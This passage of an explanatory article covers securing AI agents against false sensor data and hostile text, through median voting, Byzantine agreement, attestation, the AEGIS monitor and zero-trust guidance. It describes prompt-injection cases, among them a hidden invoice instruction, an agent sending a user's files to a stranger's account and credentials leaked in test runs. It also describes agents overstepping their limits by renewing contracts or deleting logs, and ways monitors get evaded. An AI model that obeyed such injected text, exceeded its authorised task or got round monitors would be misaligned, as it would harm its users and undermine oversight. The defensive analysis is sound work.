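A third sensor solves this if only one is false. The accurate sensors might report 24 and 25 degrees while the false one reports 60. The median, the middle value when the readings are in order, is 25. The average would be about 36, and the intruder could push it higher by reporting a bigger number.

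In general, a trusted reader that takes the median of 2*f* + 1 sensors can tolerate *f* false ones. The argument is short:

1. When the reader puts the readings in order, *f* of them lie on each side of the median.
2. If the median comes from an honest sensor, the false readings have done no harm.
3. If it comes from a false sensor, at most *f* − 1 of the other readings are false, so each side has at least one honest reading.
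4. In either case, the median lies within the range of the honest readings.

With only 2*f* sensors, *f* false ones could agree on a value, and the reader could not tell which half to trust. For a yes-or-no reading, such as whether a door is open, the median is the majority vote.

The result is only as precise as the uncompromised sensors. If one is by the window and another is above the server, their readings may differ by ten degrees, and an intruder can choose any value between them. A sensor that stops reporting should also count as one of the *f* failures, since an intruder may have silenced it.

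Ordinary software should calculate the median and pass it to the agent. If the model weighed the readings itself, an intruder could try to add a plausible explanation for the false one, as in AIOpsDoom. The software should also report a large disagreement between readings to a person, because it may be the first sign that somebody has taken over a sensor.

### When several machines have to agree

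The median rule assumes one trusted reader. A factory may instead have several controllers, so that production can continue when one fails, and they must all make the same decision. A compromised controller can report to one of the others that a valve is open and to another that it is closed.

Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), studied this problem using generals who communicate by messenger. A commander orders two lieutenants to attack or retreat, and any one of the three may be a traitor. The loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent.

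Suppose the first lieutenant receives an order to attack, but the second tells him that the order was to retreat. The first lieutenant can't tell whether the second is lying or the commander sent them different orders. If the commander is loyal, the first lieutenant has to attack, so he must attack whenever he gets this pair of messages. By the same reasoning, the second lieutenant must retreat whenever the commander tells him to. A treacherous commander can therefore make one attack and the other retreat.

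Adding a fourth general solves the problem. The commander sends an order to three lieutenants, each tells the other two what he received, and each follows the majority of the three versions he then has. If one lieutenant lies, each of the other two still has two true copies of the order. If the commander lies, all three lieutenants are loyal and end up with the same three versions, so they make the same choice.

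Lamport and colleagues prove that tolerating *f* traitors in this way takes at least 3*f* + 1 generals. If 3*f* were enough, three generals could each simulate a third of them and so tolerate one traitor, but three generals cannot tolerate a traitor. Tolerating two compromised machines therefore takes at least seven machines, whereas a trusted reader needs only five sensors.

Unforgeable signatures remove the 3*f* + 1 requirement. The second lieutenant can no longer invent an order, because he can't produce the commander's signature. If the commander signs two different orders, the lieutenants can compare them and see that he is the traitor. Three generals are then enough to tolerate one traitor. An intruder who takes over a controller can sign messages with its key, but the method still works because it only requires that nobody can forge honest machines' signatures.

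Machines can agree on a reading that is false. Lamport and colleagues point out that their methods guarantee only that every working machine uses the same input, which may be meaningless if it came from a faulty device. They recommend using several separate devices for any important input. If four controllers, or four AI agents, rely on one thermometer that gives a false reading, they will agree on the wrong action.

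The route that readings take also matters, because the proofs assume that messages arrive unaltered and that the receiver knows who sent them. If the office's three temperature sensors all send unsigned readings through one hub, an intruder on the hub can change all three, so the agent effectively has only one source.

### Sensors with the same weakness

Suppose that each of three sensors has a 0.1 probability of being under an intruder's control, independently of the others. The median fails only if the intruder controls at least two:

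P(two or three) = 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028

The 3 is the number of ways to choose the two compromised sensors. The extra sensors cut the risk from 10% to 2.8%.

If all three sensors are the same model and share a flaw, an intruder who can take over one can take over all of them. The probability of a compromised majority is then 0.1 again, the same as with a single sensor.

Most real arrangements lie in between. Say there is a 2% chance that a shared flaw gives the intruder control of every sensor, and the rest of each sensor's 10% risk is independent. The probability of losing the majority is then about 3.9% with three sensors and 2.5% with five. Adding more sensors of the same kind cannot bring it below 2%, so past a certain point it is better to buy a different kind.

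These figures understate the defender's risk because they treat intrusions like random faults. An intruder who needs two sensors and has compromised one will keep trying to compromise the second.

Attackers have exploited this kind of dependence. SentinelLABS's *fast16* describes sabotage software from 2005 that introduced small errors into precise engineering and scientific calculations. Repeating a calculation on an unaffected computer would have exposed the errors, but the software could spread to other machines on the same network, so an engineer who checked a result on a second computer might have got the same wrong answer. SentinelLABS has not established exactly what the attackers meant to sabotage.

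Independent readings should therefore come from devices that differ in manufacturer, network connection and administrator, and ideally in what they measure. In the office, the agent could compare the room's temperature with the electricity the cooling unit uses. An intruder would then have to falsify readings from two different kinds of device and keep them consistent. Before an expensive or dangerous action, a person could also go and check.

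### What attestation proves

Attestation examines the device itself. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, define the usual terms. Their document, also known as RFC 9334, comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's technical standards. It describes three main roles:

- The attester is the device whose condition is in question. A protected part of it measures the rest, for example by taking digital fingerprints of its software, and signs the results. These signed results are called evidence.
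- The verifier checks the evidence against reference values, which are known-good measurements that often come from the manufacturer.
- The relying party uses the verifier's conclusion to decide whether to trust the device.

In the office, the temperature sensor would be the attester, and the software that passes readings to the agent would be the relying party. The office or the manufacturer could run the verifier. The sensor could carry the verifier's signed conclusion, like a passport. Alternatively, the relying party could send the sensor's evidence to the verifier, as an employer requests a background check.

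The agent's own machine may also have to be an attester. One use that Birkholz and colleagues describe is protecting power grids and chemical plants, where a controller would accept commands only from a device or program that had passed attestation. A plant could then refuse an agent's commands if the agent's machine was running altered software.

Many devices take the measurements as they start. Code in read-only memory measures the program that loads the operating system, and that program measures the operating system before starting it. Malware that replaces the operating system changes its measurement but cannot change the record, because an earlier layer has already signed or protected it. This check is much stronger than asking a coding assistant to inspect the infected laptop it runs on with that laptop's own programs.

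A successful check proves that a device with a particular key was running approved software when it took the measurements. It leaves several ways for a reading to be false:

- An intruder may exploit the approved software afterwards. The verifier can send a random number for the device to sign, which proves that the signature is new, but the measurements may still date from when the device started. The webcam that Akira used had critical vulnerabilities, so it might have passed a check at startup and still run the intruders' commands later.
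- The software may receive a false signal. If someone points a heater at the temperature sensor, the sensor will correctly report hot air, and its evidence will be perfect.
- The evidence may be forged. An intruder who obtains the signing key, or takes control of the protected part of the device, can sign whatever they like. Birkholz and colleagues note that a very simple device, such as a Bluetooth speaker, may have little to protect that part except its case.

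Attestation might have exposed Stuxnet, since the malware changed the software on the controllers, but only if the evidence had reached a verifier that the malware could not influence. Attestation also helps when sensors share a flaw, which can defeat the median. If an intruder uses the flaw to install altered software on all three temperature sensors, the verifier can reject all of them. Attestation does not catch a heater pointed at one sensor, because the sensor's software is unchanged, but the median excludes that reading if the other two sensors are elsewhere in the room.

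### Attesting to what an agent does

Evidence about an agent's machine doesn't show whether the agent is following an intruder's instructions. In *Attestation is All You Need*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) proposed AEGIS, a zero trust design that also checks the agent's actions. They built it for supercomputers, where many research groups share storage and machines. An agent there has all its user's permissions, often including access to files from unrelated projects. It also routinely sends encrypted data to its model's provider, so a hijacked agent could copy files out through a connection the site allows.

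AEGIS works in four stages:

1. Before the agent starts, AEGIS receives a set of limits based on its task. They cover which files, network addresses and programs the agent may use, and how much data it may move. A person can write the limits or adapt a template, or a language model can infer them from a description of the task.
2. A monitor on each machine records the files the agent opens, the programs it starts and the connections it makes. Every second, it signs this evidence and sends it to a central verifier.
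3. The verifier compares the evidence with the limits. It also compares agents with each other, for example to notice when one writes a file that another soon reads.
4. If an agent breaks a limit, AEGIS tells the supercomputer's job scheduler how to respond. Depending on how serious the breach is, it can slow the agent, cut off shared files, pause the job, or end it and cancel the agent's credentials.

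Li and colleagues tested AEGIS on one machine against four kinds of attack. In the first three, the attacker influenced the agent through a shared data file, a shared temporary folder or a compromised tool. In the fourth, two agents cooperated to move data out. AEGIS detected each kind of attack in all three trials, typically after half a second. That delay mostly reflects the test's design, since AEGIS checked once a second and the team started each attack midway between checks. When AEGIS checked every ten seconds, the delay was five seconds.

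The median amount of data that left before detection ranged from 50 to 519 bytes, depending on the attack. That is small but enough for a password, and judging by the totals in a simulated version of the same attacks, it was nearly everything the attacks were meant to send. The trials are good evidence that AEGIS detects these attacks, but weak evidence that it stops them in time.

In the simulation, AEGIS again detected all four attacks. Three more conventional defences detected two each, and one that analysed each agent separately detected none. AEGIS detected only three without its optional list of known attack phrases, which is off by default. Such lists are easy to get around, as the filters' failures against AIOpsDoom showed. Removing any one of three other specialised checks also let one attack through, so a new kind of attack might not match any of them.

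AEGIS raised no false alarms on 42 harmless actions, but this is a small sample. If 5% of harmless actions set off an alarm, a run of 42 without one would still happen about 12% of the time. A working agent may take thousands of actions, so even a low rate of false alarms could lead staff to loosen the limits.

Li and colleagues acknowledge the main weaknesses of AEGIS. If the limits are too generous, harmful actions within them do not count as violations, so a person should review the limits for important work. AEGIS detects a forbidden action after it happens instead of preventing it. It also assumes that the core of the operating system, the monitor and the scheduler are uncompromised. An intruder with full control of a machine could falsify the evidence, as Stuxnet falsified the pressure readings.

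The paper's title is too strong for an agent that relies on sensors. Suppose an agent is allowed to switch off a cooling pump when the temperature is low. If a false reading leads the agent to switch off the pump on a hot machine, the agent has still used a permitted tool within its limits, so AEGIS has nothing to report.

### Official advice for industrial plants

Government guidance is cautious about letting agents control physical equipment at all. CISA published the main document, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, in December 2025 with other US agencies and partners from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. Its advice is voluntary. Operational technology means computers that monitor or control physical processes, such as those in a power station or waterworks.

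According to the guidance, language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. CISA bases this mainly on the models' unreliability, including their tendency to invent plausible but false information. Compromised sensors are another reason, because even a model that never invented anything would make bad decisions from false readings.

CISA expects language models to work mostly in a company's business network, on data exported from the plant, while simpler predictive models work closer to the equipment. It recommends that the plant push data out, preferably through a one-way link, so that the AI system has no lasting route in. This segmentation should work well against a hijacked agent, which would have no connection it could use to operate a valve. But it doesn't protect the agent from a compromised controller, whose false readings would leave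 through the link along with the true ones.

One of CISA's examples is a system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead so that staff can schedule repairs. CISA lists the risk that the company replaces equipment too early. A false vibration reading could cause this, but an engineer would have weeks to inspect the generator first. An agent that could stop the generator as soon as the reading changed would leave no time for inspection. The same data can therefore be good enough for planning maintenance but not for immediate control.

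Where AI influences control, CISA advises companies to limit what it can do without a person involved, warning that problems can escalate before operators notice them. If an AI system changes the control logic, the company should add safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or points where a person must step in. CISA also wants staff to practise checking the AI's output against other evidence, such as vibration, voltage or their own senses. The plant should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control if the AI fails.

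At Natanz, thresholds would not have helped against the earlier version of Stuxnet, because the replayed readings were normal. Operators were already watching the process, but they saw the same false readings as the alarm software. An alternative sensor could have exposed the attack if its readings had reached the operators without passing through the compromised controllers. A person who approves an agent's actions also needs an independent source like this, because otherwise they may only confirm that the agent has correctly read a false number.

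The fallback must also be independent. Stuxnet's earlier version attacked the system meant to protect the centrifuges, so a plant that switched from an AI agent to its conventional controllers might still be relying on compromised equipment. For some dangers, the safest last defence is mechanical, such as a spring-loaded valve that opens under high pressure without a signal from a computer.

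## Zero-trust rules applied to AI agents

Cross-checks and attestation help an agent establish whether a reading is true, while zero-trust rules determine what the agent may do with it. During 2026, government agencies, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI all published advice on applying zero trust to agents. Even well-chosen permissions can't ensure that an agent's information is true, but most of the older rules still apply and would limit the harm a misled agent can do. The main change is that a permission has to be tied to a task as well as to an agent, because an agent with a valid identity may be acting on whatever it read last.

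### What the guides ask for

The most cautious advice is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May. The US National Security Agency and the cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK co-wrote it. The agencies want each agent to have a cryptographic identity, meaning a secret key of its own that other systems can check. An organisation should keep a register of approved agents and refuse any key that isn't on it. A central service should recheck identity and permission for every request, and a person should approve any high-impact action. The agencies also advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and first considering whether a repetitive task is worth doing.

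NIST is at an earlier stage. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project on the subject. In the draft, NIST asks how organisations should identify, authenticate and control agents that act with little supervision (Biometric Update, *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*). The draft drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). NIST has published a summary of them and is still collecting feedback, according to the project's web page (NCCoE, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*).

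In March, Microsoft's *New tools and guidance* applied three rules to AI: verify explicitly, use least privilege and assume breach. Microsoft warns that an agent that has too much access or has been manipulated can become a "double agent". Much of the announcement covers tools for checking how well an organisation follows the rules. Microsoft's zero trust workshop now includes 700 security controls, which gives some idea of the work involved.

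Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026), announced on 27 May, sorts controls into three tiers. Pomerium's *Understanding Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Guide* (2026) lists them as Foundation, Enterprise and Advanced, while Anthropic's announcement calls the upper two Advanced and Optimized. Even the lowest tier requires cryptographic identities and short-lived tokens. A company that gives its agents keys that don't expire should treat this as a known gap, even if it replaces the keys regularly.

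OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) followed in August. Its central point is that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without authorising everything the agent could do there. OpenAI therefore asks companies to tie an agent's access to its current task.

### Where they disagree

The largest disagreement is about what to trust agents with. The government agencies would keep them away from sensitive work, whereas Anthropic's highest tier is meant for regulated industries and national security. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says that the company's developers now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which the company would have rejected a year earlier. OpenAI recommends starting with a narrow purpose and widening access as evidence accumulates. Anthropic and OpenAI sell agents, so they have a commercial reason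 to prefer wider use. The agencies' rule is safer but offers little help to a company that already uses agents for sensitive work.

The guides also differ on which controls are basic. The agencies recommend attestation and a new permission check for every request, without reserving either for high-risk organisations. Anthropic's guide introduces both only at the Advanced tier. The check on every request seems worth having much earlier. In one of the agencies' examples, a customer support agent keeps relying on an approval granted at startup, even after an intruder has taken over one of its components. The intruder can then use account functions that should have required a new check.

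Microsoft expects more from the network than Anthropic does. It lists network defences that inspect agents' behaviour and block prompt injections, while Anthropic's guide treats network segmentation as a backup defence. Inspection may catch crude attacks, but companies shouldn't depend on it, because the detectors that Pasquini and colleagues tested missed nearly all the false diagnoses in AIOpsDoom.

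Anthropic's advice on incident response is harder to interpret because its guide recommends automating "the bookkeeping around incidents, not the decisions" and leaves containment to people, yet Pomerium's summary lists automatic containment in the Enterprise tier. OpenAI offers a sensible compromise in which software takes only containment steps that people have approved beforehand and whose effects are limited. This would let software revoke one agent's token, but probably not shut down a group of servers.

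### Six rules, tested on agents

| Rule | What carries over | What has to change | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify identity | Every caller proves who it is | Each agent has its own identity, linked to a user and a task | Show whose text prompted a request |
| Verify the device | The machine's software and condition are inputs to the decision | Checks also cover the agent's tools, settings and memory | Reveal hostile text on a healthy machine |
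| Least privilege | No access beyond what the job needs | Access lasts for one task, and the agent gets less freedom to choose actions | Prevent misuse of access the task needs |
| Segmentation | No unnecessary connections | Each service checks its callers, and reading is separate from acting | Stop false data on a permitted connection |
| Continuous monitoring | Records of requests and alerts for odd ones | Records link each action to a task and its sources | Recognise harm that looks like normal work |
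| Assume breach | Plans for an intruder on the network | Anything the agent reads may be hostile | Identify which source is false |

### Identity for the agent, the user and the task

An agent that runs under an employee's account leaves records that look like the employee's work. ADAPT's *Agentic AI will break security models built for human users* reports that the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, advises separating an agent's own permissions from those it uses on behalf of a person. The group also rejects the usual practice of checking someone at login and trusting them for the rest of the session. An agent's situation can change within seconds if it reads a hostile web page, but it still has the same key afterward.

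Anthropic's Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work, shows one way to keep the agent's identity separate from the user's. The user's credentials stay in the computer's password store. The agent's code runs in a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside the real one) that receives a limited token for that session. Anthropic can revoke the token without affecting the user's account. A thief who copied the token would get only that session's access, not everything the user can reach.

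Strong identity stops impostors and lets investigators find out which agent did what, but it does little against an intruder who steers the real agent. The agencies describe a purchasing agent with wide access to finance systems, email and contracts. An intruder takes over a minor tool the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through the agent. Every action carries the agent's genuine identity, so the records look legitimate and the intrusion takes longer to detect.

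### Checking more than the machine

A laptop's hardware and software can stay healthy while the behaviour of an agent running on it changes, because the agent also depends on its model, tools, instruction files and memory. OpenAI recommends keeping a list of the software behind each agent and reviewing important changes. For example, an update might let a connection edit records it could previously only read. The agent shouldn't be able to use this new ability until someone has approved it.

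Remote tools are harder to check than local ones. Anthropic points out that a company can inspect a tool installed on its own machines and keep it at that version, whereas the operator of a remote tool can change it at any time. Memory is also a risk, because if hostile text gets into an agent's saved notes, the agent loads it again in every later session, and a check of the operating system would not detect it.

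AI agents should not trust local files by default either. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws in which Claude Code processed a project's settings before asking the user whether to trust the folder. Whoever wrote the settings could therefore influence the program without the user's consent. Anthropic fixed each flaw by making the program wait for the user's answer.

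### Permission for a task

OpenAI uses the example of a subscription renewal to explain why least privilege for an agent as a whole isn't enough. An agent that processes invoices notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that it can keep working. The supplier is on the approved list and the price is within the agent's spending limit, but nobody has authorised a new contract. An employee would probably recognise the renewal as a new commitment and ask. Conventional software would stop because it had no rule for renewals. The agent may decide that the renewal is part of its job.

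Task-scoped permissions work roughly like this:

1. When a user gives the agent a task, an access service creates a task token that records the user, the agent and the permitted purpose.
2. When the agent needs a particular system, its software exchanges the task token for a short-lived credential that covers one resource and one kind of action.
3. The system checks that credential and applies its own rules, such as a payment limit.
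4. If the agent needs something outside the task, it has to ask for a new permission, which may require a person's approval.
5. When the task ends, the temporary credentials expire.

The invoice agent could get a credential for paying an approved invoice, but not for signing a contract. Whether this works depends on how well someone has described the task, because a token for "keep invoice processing running" might also cover renewing a contract.

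Anthropic's guide also adopts "least agency", an idea promoted by OWASP, a group that publishes advice on software security. The newsletter Resilient Cyber explains that an agent should have the least autonomy, as well as the least access, that its task needs. If it has to look up customers in a database, the company can give it a form to fill in instead of letting it write its own queries. Koutidis and colleagues' fixed list of security responses follows the same principle.

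Permissions that are harmless separately, such as reading confidential files and sending outside email, can be dangerous together. OpenAI therefore advises companies to test an agent's tools in combination.

### Segmentation at the service and at the exit

An intruder who reaches a boundary between network segments can often get through it if the services on the other side accept any caller. Anthropic's guide therefore recommends that each service accept connections only from callers listed in its policy. A similar rule was missing in the Akira case, where a file server accepted requests from a webcam.

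The agencies also recommend separating agents' functions, so that one agent reads and another acts, with strict controls on what passes between them. The agent that reads the printer's log could not then open the contracts folder, though it could still pass on a false diagnosis.

Outgoing connections need the same care. An outsider showed Anthropic that hostile text in a file could lead Claude Cowork to send a user's documents to a stranger's Anthropic account. The network filter allowed the connection because Cowork needs to contact Anthropic's servers to work. It checked the destination but not whose account would receive the files. Anthropic now blocks requests to that address unless they carry the session's token. An office that lets its agent use a file-sharing website has a similar problem, because allowing the website also allows uploads to anyone's account there.

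### Records that explain an action

Logging rules are easy to apply to AI agents, provided that the agents can't alter the logs. The agencies want agents to have no write access to logs and a person to review any request to delete them. In one of their examples, an insider gets an update agent to delete firewall logs during routine maintenance, which it can do because it has broad access to the file system. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also suggested live monitoring and a way to halt an agent, in separate advice published in July on agents used for cyber defence.

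An investigator needs to know which task an agent was doing and what it had read beforehand, as well as what it did. According to Anthropic, once hostile text has led an agent to send data out, a log of its actions shows only a successful, authorised request. OpenAI recommends recording the user, task, action, destination, approvals and result, but warns against saving all the content, which could expose private information, as Cursor's stolen traces did.

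Isolation can make monitoring worse. Business customers asked Anthropic why their endpoint detection and response (EDR) software couldn't see inside Cowork's virtual machine. The isolation that confined the agent also blocked the software. Administrators can collect event logs afterwards, but Anthropic accepts that this isn't the same as live monitoring. Customers have to choose between restricting what the agent can reach and letting their security team monitor it more closely.

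### Assuming that the text is hostile

"Assume breach" originally meant distrusting the network. For an agent, it also has to mean distrusting documents, web pages and tool output, including those from inside the company. OpenAI asks companies to prevent such material from authorising any consequential action on its own. It also adds to David C's worst-case test by asking what the agent could complete before a person or another system has to make a separate decision.

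A company also has to plan how to stop an agent, which means both ending its task and cancelling its token. Ending the task may leave a valid token with another service, and cancelling the token may not stop work that has already begun. The agencies recommend favouring actions that staff can reverse, which helps if an agent changes a setting but not if it leaks a file.

### An invoice from a compromised supplier

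Suppose the employee in the example office asks the agent to pay the repair firm's latest invoice. An intruder controls the firm's email account and has added text to the invoice that the agent treats as part of its task. The agent asks the accounting system to change the firm's bank details before making the payment. The request goes through these checks:

- **Identity:** it passes, because the agent uses its own key and is on the office's register.
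- **Device:** it passes, because the agent's machine is up to date and running approved software.
- **Network:** it passes, because the agent needs to reach the accounting system to pay invoices.
- **Role:** it passes if the office has given the agent general permission to manage supplier payments.
- **Past behaviour:** it probably passes, because suppliers do sometimes change banks.
- **Task:** it fails if the agent's credential covers only one payment to the account already on record.

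Even without the last check, the accounting system could limit the harm by holding any change of bank details until an employee had phoned the firm on a number the office already had. A payment limit would cap the loss. Li and colleagues describe the same pattern on supercomputers, where a hijacked agent passes both authentication and authorisation.

Now suppose the repair firm is dishonest and bills for a visit that never took place. The agent pays the right firm, at the right account, for an amount within the limit, so every check passes, including the one on the task. Only a separate record of the visit, or an employee who knows that nobody came, could expose the false invoice.

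### When another agent makes the request

Models have treated requests from other agents as more reliable than requests from strangers. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models that were current in July 2025 on requests to install harmful software. Seventeen complied when the request came from a user, 15 when it came from a document the agent had looked up, and all 18 when it came from another agent.

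Only one model had refused the user, so the contrast between users and agents is narrower than it sounds. The experiment is better evidence that those models were easy to misuse in general. Newer models are probably more resistant, given GPT-5.5's results in tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, but the boundary laundering shown by the same researchers is still a weakness.

The agencies recommend that agents authenticate every call to one another. This proves which agent sent a message, but the sender may be repeating something hostile. Anthropic describes a trade-off in having a separate agent read untrusted material and return only a few facts. This protects the main agent from the original text, but it gives attackers a new route if the main agent trusts those facts more because they came from another agent. *Secure Multi-LLM Agentic AI and Agentification for Edge General Intelligence by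 Zero-Trust* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that software should check every message between models before anything acts on it. Labels like those in multi-CaMeL make this more practical.

The agencies also suggest having agents check each other's work and requiring several agents to agree on actions with moderate stakes. This offers less protection than it appears to if the agents run the same model or read the same log, because a single flaw or false entry can mislead all of them. Two agents that read the repair firm's false invoice would probably both approve it.

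### Is access the right thing to control?

Supporters argue that zero trust needs no rewriting for AI agents. The article *Zero Trust, Zero Citations* criticises Anthropic's guide for its history and lack of sources, but defends the engineering. It cites Sean Connelly, a co-author of NIST's zero trust document, who says that the basic tactics still apply to agents. There is a good argument for this, because zero trust was a response to intruders with genuine passwords, staff who abused their positions and infected company-issued laptops. In each case, a person or program that should not have been trusted was using valid credentials. A hijacked agent is another example, and a policy can limit its reach even if no one knows why it made a request.

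Connelly also recommends asking, as Anthropic's guide does, whether a control makes an attack impossible or "just tedious". An AI attacker doesn't get bored, so controls that rely on tedium have lost much of their value. The article includes the objection that attackers still have to pay for the models they use. This is reasonable, but the expense protects valuable targets least, because an attacker will spend more to reach them.

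Critics reply that these rules check who is asking and what they may access, but not why. Li and colleagues write that the defender's tools check "identity, but not intent". Rosenquist, in *Anthropic AI Security Framework is a Start but Fails to Deliver*, objects that the guide reuses methods designed for slower and more predictable systems. The rules are hardest to apply to open-ended tasks, such as finding out why scans keep failing, because nobody knows at the start what access the agent will need. Broad permissions would let a misled agent do harm, while narrow ones would make it stop repeatedly to ask for more access.

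A policy can't contain the whole purpose of a task, as the critics say, but it can often contain enough to prevent the worst results. Paying one invoice is easy to describe in advance. For the failing scans, the office could give the agent broad read access to device records, block it from sending anything outside, and require a new permission for each repair. The agent might still get the cause wrong, but it couldn't change the server because of a line in the printer's log until somebody had reviewed the request.

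### Evidence that the rules work

There is much more guidance on agents than measurement of whether it works. The government agencies and OpenAI give no figures for how much harm their recommended controls prevent, and *Zero Trust, Zero Citations* objects that Anthropic's guide cites no sources.

Anthropic reports that in February 2026 one of its researchers tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a task that included sending credentials to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 repeats of the task. Defences in the model had little to detect, because the request came from the real user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network connections would stop such an attack, which makes sense, but it gave no results for the same test with those limits in place. It also reports that Claude Code's auto mode, in which software decides which actions are safe enough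 to approve, stops about 83% of the actions in which the agent goes further than it should.

The AEGIS trials tested enforced limits more directly, but they were small and provided little evidence that the limits stop data in time. CaMeL has the best comparison of attacks with and without a defence, though its results have little bearing on identity checks or network segments.

The incidents at Hugging Face and Salesloft offer some evidence that boundaries can matter in ordinary networks. A credential shared between clusters made the Hugging Face incident much worse, while email tokens with narrow permissions contained part of the Salesloft one. These cases don't show how much harm a typical company would avoid by adopting zero trust.

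The effect of zero trust would be difficult to measure by comparing companies. Resilient Cyber, whose writer worked on zero trust in the US government, says most organisations are still around the first two of the four stages in CISA's maturity model. Those that have gone further may also have larger security teams and newer equipment, so fewer break-ins wouldn't prove that zero trust was the reason. Agents are easier to study because researchers could give the same agent the same tasks and attacks, with and without task-scoped permissions, and count the harmful actions it took and the tasks it completed.

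### What the rules cost

Approval requests lose their value when people see too many. Anthropic found that Claude Code's users approved about 93% of requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, but Anthropic also found that people paid less attention as the number of requests grew. Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, though they also interrupted the agent more often when it went off course.

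Fixed boundaries can reduce the number of approval decisions users have to make. When Anthropic added a sandbox that let Claude Code work freely inside one folder but blocked the network by default, permission requests fell by 84%, so users could give each remaining request more thought. OpenAI adds that an approval request should describe the effect, the resource and the destination. An employee can judge a request to "change the repair firm's bank account" much better than one that only names an accounting tool.

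But somebody has to maintain the boundaries. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring. Task permissions, tool lists and the register of agents also need updating. Without this maintenance, an agent will either fail at legitimate work or keep access it no longer needs. Resilient Cyber doubts that companies that haven't finished segmenting their networks for people will manage the finer segmentation agents require.

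OpenAI warns that strict controls may also push staff towards less governed alternatives if they make legitimate work difficult. For example, the permissions a company sets for its approved agent don't apply when an employee pastes contracts into a personal chatbot account. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job* describes the company's own approach, which is to give a new capability to a small group, watch the records and then expand access. This lets administrators find out which restrictions block real work before the whole company depends on the agent.

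A small office can't maintain hundreds of controls, but it can give the agent its own account, start with read-only access and keep permanent keys out of its reach. It can also set the accounting system to require an employee's approval for new bank details, which is sensible even without an agent.
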